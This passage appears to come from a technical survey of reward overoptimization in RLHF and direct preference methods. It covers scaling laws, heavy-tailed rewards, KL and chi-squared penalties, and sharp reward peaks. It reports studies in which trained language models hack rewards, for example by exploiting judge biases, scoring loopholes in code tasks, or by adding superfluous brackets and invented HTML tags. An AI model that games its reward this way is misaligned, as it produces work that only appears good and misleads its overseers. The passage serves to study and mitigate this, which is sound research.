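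With three ranked responses, the pairwise targets conflict because the margin between the first and third must equal the sum of the margins between adjacent responses. The compromise depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to separate this effect from the reference policy's. If judges always prefer A to B and B to C, and the data contains all three equally often, the optimal difference in log-ratios between A and B is 1/(3β). If C makes up 80% of the sampled responses, the difference shrinks to 1/(10β). Data from a better policy, which rarely produces C, would bring the difference close to 1/(2β).

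*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses, not the policy's overall distance from the reference. Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the optimum is not unique when some responses are missing from the data. For example, if three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the dataset compares only the first two, with one vote for each, any policy that makes those two equally likely minimizes both the DPO and IPO losses. Such a policy's KL from the reference is 0.41 nats if it never produces the third response and nearly 1.10 nats if it produces it almost every time.

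### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each at seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. They measured win rate and KL after one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints.

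For all three methods, win rates first rose with KL and then fell. Runs with weak KL constraints usually did best after only 25% of the epoch, then got worse as KL continued to rise. This is what one would expect if the implied margins keep growing after the useful part of the preference data has been learned. The win rates also fitted a curve from Gao and colleagues' work on RLHF,

win rate = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL

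where a and b are fitted constants. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in d did about as well.

The value of β clearly affected the final KL for every method, which is consistent with training stopping well before the limit Azar and colleagues describe. IPO drifted less than DPO at the same β and overoptimized less. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest model reached much higher KLs under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately.

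SLiC complicates the case for fixed margins because its loss stops pushing a pair apart once the implied margin reaches 1, yet it performed much like DPO. This may be because SLiC leaves larger margins alone, whereas IPO's squared loss pulls a margin back when it overshoots the target. The effect of a given β also varies somewhat across methods and papers. Rafailov and colleagues' version of IPO has a target margin of 1, twice the target in Azar and colleagues' version, so it permits twice the difference in log-ratios at the same β.

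Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the final policy here as well. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied reward had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute much of the problem to responses outside the dataset, whose probabilities the losses barely constrain. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. On the summarization task, the implied reward also correlated with response length, most strongly in the smaller models and under tight KL limits. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the overoptimization.

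## When further optimization starts to hurt

Overoptimization begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. Researchers locate this point either by the KL divergence the policy has reached or by the number of training steps. A change to the reward can shift the KL divergence at which overoptimization begins without changing the number of steps, or the reverse.

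If the gold reward peaks at a fixed KL, a policy that drifts faster reaches the peak in fewer steps. When Gao and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d = √KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose the gold reward peaks at 20 nats, where d is about 4.5. The policy reaches the peak at about step 450 if d grows by 0.01 per step, but at about step 225 if d grows by 0.02 per step, even though the reward model is no less reliable.

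Multiplying the rewards by a constant greater than one should therefore mainly change how many steps the policy takes to reach peak performance. Under plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty, the policy goes through the same changes faster, so its performance peaks at the same KL after fewer steps. Adam cancels most of this effect, so the KL and the number of steps at the peak both stay about the same. With a KL penalty, a larger reward scale may let the policy drift past a peak it would otherwise not have reached.

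Higher reward variance also speeds up drift, but it should change the KL at which true quality peaks only if the proxy tracks that quality better or worse.

### The laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to follow instructions, using proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and the team trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized against each proxy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

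The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but along different curves:

best-of-n: gold gain = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The fitted constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula can't hold at very small KLs, because its slope at zero is infinite.

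Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2b · d = 0, so d = a/(2b). For RL, a − b · log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1). The table shows an example with invented constants.

| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | RL (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 148 nats |

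(A caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but this is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. The maximum itself is a²/(4b).)

Changing the units of the gold reward multiplies a and b by the same factor, so the peak stays at the same KL. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy rewards only after the experiments, to make the curves comparable. They reason that rescaling beforehand would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, and probably would not have affected RL, because of the Adam optimizer.

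### What moves the peak

The peak came later with larger reward models. In the RL runs, a could be held constant across reward model sizes, while b fell as the models grew. The peak is very sensitive to b because b appears inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the RL peak from 20 to 41 nats.

More preference data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it.

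Policy size made less difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger one started out better and gained less. It also drifted more slowly per step, so it must have taken more steps to reach its peak.

RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach overoptimization. Best-of-n selects among samples from the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each RL step builds on the last, and part of the resulting drift doesn't increase the reward. A KL that is safe for one method therefore doesn't indicate what is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although RL starts with a larger gap between the scores and reaches a higher gold peak.

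In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. It raised the proxy reward at that KL, widening the gap between the two, and made the policy settle at a lower KL. Its effect on the gold reward was therefore the same as stopping training early, though they warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Early stopping would have done the same if the run with the weaker penalty had already passed its peak.

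Collecting fresh preference data and retraining the reward model partway through should delay the peak. If a and b stay the same and each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, the RL law adds b · d · log k to the final gold gain. In the example, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.0, and four would raise it to 4.3. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail once the rounds become too short. According to the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, experiments by Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

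### Signal and noise

One explanation for the gap between proxy and gold scores is that optimization selects for errors along with quality. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Among responses with a given proxy score, the expected true reward is then

E[true | proxy] = mean true + (proxy − mean proxy) · Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(error))

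The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy gain that is real. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above the mean is only 2 points better on average.

In this model, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, because the fraction of each proxy gain that is real is always positive. Even if the error has 99 times the variance of the true reward, 1% of each gain is real.

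Combining this model with the exponential tilt shows that error variance increases drift without changing the gain in true reward. Suppose β = 1 and the true reward has a variance of 1. If the error also has a variance of 1, the optimal policy drifts 1 nat and gains 2 points of proxy reward, of which 1 point is real. Raising the error variance to 3 doubles the drift to 2 nats and the proxy gain to 4 points, but the real gain is still 1 point.

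Since the gold reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that there was another cause. They consider heavy-tailed errors possible, but think it more likely that the proxies failed on responses unlike their training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data, and then keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They associate the coefficient a with independent noise and b with this kind of failure, but a fitted curve can't confirm that the two causes separate this way.

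A small example shows how a decline can happen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The proxy therefore ranks the two common responses correctly but ranks the rare, worst response above both. The table gives the optimal policy at several values of β.

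| β | Probability of the bad response | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

At first, the policy gains quality by shifting probability from the second response to the first. Once the second has almost disappeared, the policy can only raise the proxy reward by writing the bad response more often. True quality peaks at a KL of about 0.38 nats, near β = 0.09. Doubling the rewards at β = 0.1 has the same effect as halving β to 0.05. Either change takes the policy past the peak, which stays at the same KL. The initial reward variance is of little use for predicting this decline, because the bad response accounts for only 8% of it.

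### Revised laws

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data to the law. In its theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. No policy with a KL of at most K can then gain more than

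σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

At low KL, the ceiling follows the familiar square-root relation. Beyond a KL of log(1 + 2pM), further drift can't raise the ceiling because the data contain too little information about which responses are best. If p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases this KL threshold from 8.7 to 13.3 nats and raises the ceiling by only 24%. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, the paper uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data. With such a proxy, excess drift is wasteful but harmless, so true reward declines only if the reward model is worse than this proxy.

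The paper tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With best-of-n and the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The first two fits are so close that the exact form is uncertain. The pattern also held when simulated disagreement changed a third of the labels. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighted sample that approximates the exponential tilt. RL uses more KL than these methods for the same improvement, so a KL limit based on this law would probably be too tight for a policy trained with RL.

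*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes of further optimization: true quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start. The paper presents a theorem that under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward.

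The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The theorem holds if expected true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that condition, someone who stops at the first sign of decline may miss a higher peak.

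### Peaks in recent training runs

Recent experiments have found the same rise and fall with judge models and newer policies, though most report it by training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. A cheap judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored each response against a list of criteria, producing the proxy score. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a gold score to responses to a separate set of questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score on the same questions kept rising to 72%. The table compares the peak gold score with the average over steps 400 to 600.

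| Policy size | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The declines show no consistent trend with policy size, in line with Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policies. The subject matters much more, with losses of 3 to 5 points in medicine and 16 to 22 in science. A difference in reward scale can't explain this gap between subjects, because GRPO standardizes rewards.

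Yang and colleagues also tried scoring each group of responses on a random subset of the criteria, so that no single criterion was rewarded at every step. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score still peaked near step 200, but it then fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with all of them.

A better judge can also help, within limits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges greatly reduced the number of criteria that the policy met only in appearance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on errors in reward checks, reports that with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, the criteria left out things that mattered, and judges who compared the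 responses without the list of criteria preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

Some studies measure when a particular exploit becomes dominant rather than when quality peaks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters wrote code and could exploit a loophole in the scoring. They define onset as the first step at which at least half the responses exploit the loophole. True performance may start to fall before then.

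Onset varied with the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the problems, even when the starting policy was the same. A policy that used the exploit more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Onset came earlier with more responses per prompt, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. An exploit with a 1% chance of appearing in each response appears in about 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64.

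Repeated runs with identical settings also differed considerably. Deng and colleagues' simulator, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with the target settings. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a change to the reward has shifted the step at which onset occurs.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases. According to *Checking the Checkers*, policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely related to the task took longer to exploit.

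*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for such delays. It compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that scores only certain responses differently. For a simplified linear policy, the two runs stay close for a guaranteed length of time. Each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of the wrongly scored responses extends that time by the same amount. The errors are harmless early in training but may become harmful later.

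Exploits also appear in agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to act in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward created a gap between the two measures that the starting models did not have.

When the reward favors the wrong behavior from the start, accuracy can begin to fall almost immediately, even at a low KL. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45. The logged KL was still only 0.007. If this is an average per token, as is common in GRPO code, it is about 2 nats over a 300-token response. The early accuracy figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, but the decline continued, and by the end of training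 accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

### Do high-variance proxies peak earlier?

Reward signals with higher variance or sharpness should make performance peak after fewer training steps because the policy drifts faster, so a run of fixed length is more likely to pass the peak. The evidence that performance also peaks at a lower KL divergence is much weaker.

The closest evidence comes from Razin and colleagues' proxy runs, in which the gold reward leveled off earlier. Their trained proxies all had higher variance than the gold reward, but they were also less accurate, and the lower accuracy alone could explain the earlier leveling-off.

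Comparing the proxies suggests the opposite. Razin and colleagues report that reward models tended to cause reward hacking if they were accurate on the preference dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses. In their main experiment, the proxies that best fit this description had the lowest variance of the five trained models. A direct test would have to change the variance without changing the proxy's errors, and record both the KL and the step at which the gold reward peaked.

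The source of the variance may matter more than the amount. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a preference model that scores responses on three dimensions, which roughly correspond to qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. They argue that when a policy starts to exploit one dimension, the variance between its responses concentrates in that dimension. Their training code tracks each dimension's share of the total variance. If the shares move too far from their starting values, the code lowers the dominant dimension's weight and raises β.

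A model trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. That result reflects the whole method, including separate normalization of each dimension, so it doesn't show how reliably the variance shares detect when reward hacking begins.

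## Rewards with extreme outliers

Two rewards with the same variance can allow very different gains in average reward for the same policy drift. Suppose one reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and another is 1,000 for one response in a million and 0 for the rest, so its variance is also 1. Raising the rare response's probability to 0.001 increases the average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of 0.006 nats from the original policy. Under the normal reward, no policy with the same KL divergence can gain more than 0.11.

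The variance doesn't show whether the spread comes from many moderate differences or a few enormous ones. In this example, the later terms of the cumulant expansion distinguish the two cases, but for some rewards those terms are infinite.

### Light and heavy tails

A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) · P(r > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 samples from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a power law. The normal samples span less than 10, while the power-law samples include values around 400.

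If the reward has a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a score above x is 1/x² for x above 1. Scores above one million then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². If a trained policy raises this to 0.001 and keeps everything else in proportion, the drift is

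KL = 0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.020 nats

The average reward rises by about 2,000, because scores above one million average two million. A policy that instead gives a probability of 0.00001 to scores above one billion gains about 20,000 points with less drift (0.0003 nats). No KL limit, however tight, therefore caps the average reward.

Under a normal reward, shifting a little probability onto extreme scores achieves almost nothing. Scores more than ten standard deviations above the mean have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Raising this to 0.001 uses 0.045 nats of KL and increases the mean reward by 0.01 standard deviations, whereas the exponential tilt increases it by 0.30 for the same KL. The KL required depends on the logarithm of a response's rarity. For a normal reward, that logarithm grows with the square of the score, so the KL per point of reward rises as scores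 become more extreme. It falls for a power law, because the logarithm of rarity then grows only with the logarithm of the score.

This power law has infinite variance, but the problem also occurs with finite variance. If the tail falls as 1/x³, for example, the variance is finite and a policy can still gain any amount of reward at any KL above zero.

### When a weaker penalty helps

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that this construction works for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. It also works for language models, as long as the reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL does limit the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as KL does.

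If the proxy reward is the sum of a light-tailed true value and an error that makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no more true value than the reference policy. The error does not have to be independent of the true value.

The positive result assumes that the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, that the true value has no upper limit, and that the proxy has a continuous distribution. The optimal policy's true value then grows without limit as β approaches zero. The tilt exp((value + error)/β) splits into one factor for the value and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the tilt raises the true value exactly as it would if there were no error. The signal-and-noise model with normal errors is a special case.

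The paper's definition of a light tail is slightly too broad for this theorem. Suppose the error is exponentially distributed with mean 1, which counts as light-tailed, and the true value is standard normal. The optimum exists only for β above 1 and raises the true value by 1/β, so weakening the penalty can never raise it by more than 1 point.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reaches similar conclusions for a policy that keeps only responses above a proxy threshold, again assuming that the error and the true value are independent. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to its starting level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. The average grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit.

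Independence is a strong assumption, and without it light tails guarantee much less. The paper gives an example in which the true value is standard normal and the error averages zero at every true value. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the average true value tends to 1, not 0 as the paper states, because among responses with large errors, those with higher true values need less error to pass. With either limit, the true value stops improving while the proxy keeps rising. The paper suggests that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

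Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study dependence between the true value and the error. When the two are jointly normal, selecting for a high proxy keeps raising the true value if the true value has the larger variance. If the error has the larger variance, the true value can fall, but only if it is negatively correlated with the proxy from the start. A jointly normal model therefore can't produce a rise followed by a fall in the true value.

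In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) describe a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur on responses with low true value. Selecting for a high proxy then pushes the true value toward its minimum of zero, which they call strong Goodhart. In weak Goodhart, further optimization is merely useless. Surprisingly, the true value falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the error's tail falls as 1/x², doubling the threshold cuts the true value to a quarter, and if it falls as 1/x³, to an eighth. The tail alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm optimization does.

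### Do reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since a chat model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens, the evidence favors light tails.

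Sampling can't reveal much about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the team also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would drift 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out rarer outliers.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that heavy tails are easy to misdiagnose. It examined toxicity scores for 30,000 responses from each of four chat models. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the standard estimate gave shape parameters of 0.91 to 1.21, which indicate very heavy tails (any value above zero means heavy). These high values were an artifact of scores piling up near 1. After a logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. An earlier comparison with 2,000 prompts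 had shown a difference of 0.28 between two versions of one model, but it shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

The same statistical problems would affect a judge model that grades on a fixed scale, although toxicity scores are not themselves training rewards. The logit transform doesn't change rankings, so ranking benchmarks can't detect heavy tails either.

Combining rewards doesn't generally remove a heavy tail, because the component with the heaviest tail tends to produce the most extreme totals. Rewards in agent tasks may also be naturally heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of stock trading, where the profits themselves are heavy-tailed, so capping the reward would hide real gains and losses.

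### Can training find the outliers?

The theorems show that certain policies exist, but not that training reaches them. In the power-law example, a run with 1,000 batches of 8,192 responses would have about a 1 in 120,000 chance of sampling any score above one million if the policy stayed at its starting point.

The policy would probably encounter milder outliers, though, since about eight of those 8 million responses would score above 1,000. If these resemble responses with even higher scores, reinforcing them could lead the policy toward those responses. GRPO slows this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so a single outlier in a group of 16 can't have an advantage above 3.9, however high its score. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also found that, in theorem proving, GRPO mainly sharpens the existing distribution and can reduce the number of problems solved when the model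 has many attempts.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso expect that training with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and KL than find a policy with almost no drift. They are more concerned about training with a fixed KL limit. They argue that once the proxy reward is very large, a policy gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether outliers cause harm in a real training run in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and gave the proxy reward heavier tails by raising its absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and restoring the sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the ranking stays the same. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then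 collapsed as the policy drifted, while the proxy generally kept rising. Extreme rewards can therefore do harm even without the extremely rare responses in the theorems. However, the transform also flattens small differences between ordinary responses, so it changes more than the tail.

Rewards on text of limited length are always bounded, so they can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. For scores that span a range R, the sub-Gaussian ceiling on the gain is R · √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02 nats, the ceiling is 0.1 for scores between 0 and 1, but 100,000 for scores between 0 and one million. A bound is therefore useful only if it is close to the scores of ordinary responses.

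Policies can also exploit rewards that have no outliers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one 0-or-1 reward for a correct answer and another for a negative answer. The model learned to give negative answers 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 31.0% when trained on correctness alone. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 didn't help, and β = 1 prevented almost all learning.

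### Chi-squared penalties

KL allows the heavy-tail construction because it charges only the logarithm of a response's probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead, which charges the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1

The average is over the trained policy's responses. In the power-law example, the policy with a KL of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about one million.

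The gain in reward is the covariance between the reward and the probability ratio under the reference policy, so it is at most σ · √χ². If χ² is bounded, a finite reward variance is therefore enough to bound the gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's responses, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be their standard deviations there. If ρ is positive and the trained policy never writes a response that the reference policy could not, then

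true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

The proof splits the standardized proxy into ρ times the standardized true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that must come from true reward. The proof doesn't assume light tails or independence. Because the bound measures gains in standard deviations, multiplying the proxy by a constant doesn't change it. The matching penalty is √χ² with a coefficient of σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²), so doubling the reward scale doubles the coefficient.

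The guarantee is weak at the amounts of drift common in RLHF. Chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so a KL of 8 nats per response means it is at least 2,980. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by 24 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 9.16 without a penalty. The starting policy scored 16.37. Most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. The chi-squared runs varied less than the KL runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.27. The difference of 0.13 between the two medians is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation, so it could be chance.

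Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). With these penalties, the gold reward usually rose and leveled off instead of collapsing. But they used the same coefficient for every penalty, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher is never smaller than the KL. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a stronger penalty. They also prove that best-of-n sampling keeps the gain finite for a class of moderately heavy tails. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely.

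### Which KL direction detects a new mode

A policy that exploits an outlier develops a new mode, a cluster of similar responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Li and colleagues compared how the two directions of KL measure this change. In their example, the reference is a standard normal distribution, and the trained policy moves 5% of its probability to a cluster six standard deviations away. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the direction used in the standard objective, is 0.704 nats, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.0505 nats.

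The swapped KL averages over the reference policy's samples, which almost never include responses from a new mode. If a policy moves a share ε of its probability to a new mode, the swapped KL is at most −log(1 − ε), however strange the new responses are. It is better at detecting when a mode disappears. When a policy dropped one of two existing modes, the swapped KL was 8.31 nats and the standard KL was 0.689 nats.

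Li and colleagues also trained models on one reward at a time. On mathematics, the easily exploited rewards produced 2.8 to 23 times as much standard KL per token as the correctness reward, but only 0.2 to 2.8 times as much swapped KL. Measuring KL per response instead of per token can reverse the order. In one comparison, the standard KL was 4.18 nats per token for a model rewarded for brevity and 1.01 for one rewarded for correctness. If the first model writes 9 tokens and the second writes 300, the totals are 38 and 303 nats.

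Those exploits had taken over the policy, which makes them much easier to detect than a rare one. In the power-law example, the standard KL is 0.020 nats and the swapped KL is 0.001, both too small to notice in an ordinary drift of 8 nats. A batch of 512 responses would contain none from the new mode 60% of the time. When one did appear, its log-ratio would be about 21 or more, so the largest log-ratio in each batch is probably a better warning sign than the average.

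## Sharp peaks in the reward

A hacked response can earn a moderately high reward, rather than an extreme one, and lose it after a trivial edit. In one experiment described below, a policy earned undeserved reward from a judge model by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags to its answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that hacked responses often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the response or in the policy's weights makes the reward collapse. If so, training that favors broad peaks should reduce reward hacking without keeping the policy close to the reference.

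### Sharpness and variance

Reward variance depends on the differences in reward between all pairs of responses, weighted by how often the policy samples them, while sharpness depends only on the differences between similar responses. In the Australian example, the two Canberra answers differ only by a full stop. The reward gap between them contributes 0.1% of the variance under the "plain" reward and 46% under the "sharp" one, where it teaches the policy to add a full stop. Under "plain", 92% of the variance comes from the gap between Canberra and Sydney, which teaches the policy something useful.

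A large reward gap between nearly identical responses suggests an error in the proxy reward only if true quality changes gradually. In arithmetic, changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, and a good reward should then change abruptly. Shrinking all reward differences would therefore slow useful learning too.

### From flat optima to accurate rewards

A maximum is flat if no weight change up to a certain size lowers the expected proxy reward by more than a small amount. Two responses form a sharp pair if the distance between them is at most δ but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Ackermann and colleagues first prove that a flat maximum limits how often the policy produces sharp pairs. Their proof assumes a policy that produces a mean response plus Gaussian noise Z:

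P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r), with r = (K/δ − G)/M

M limits how quickly the proxy's slope can change between responses, and G is an upper limit on the slope at the mean response. A flatter maximum gives a lower G and a larger r, so only unusually large noise can produce a sharp pair.

They then prove that sharp pairs make the proxy worse at predicting preferences. This step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, which means that two responses' true rewards differ by at most a constant ℓ times the distance between them. If K is greater than ℓδ, then

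excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(ℓδ))² · P(sharp pair)

where σ converts a margin into a preference probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss minus that of the true reward, measured on pairs of the current policy's responses.

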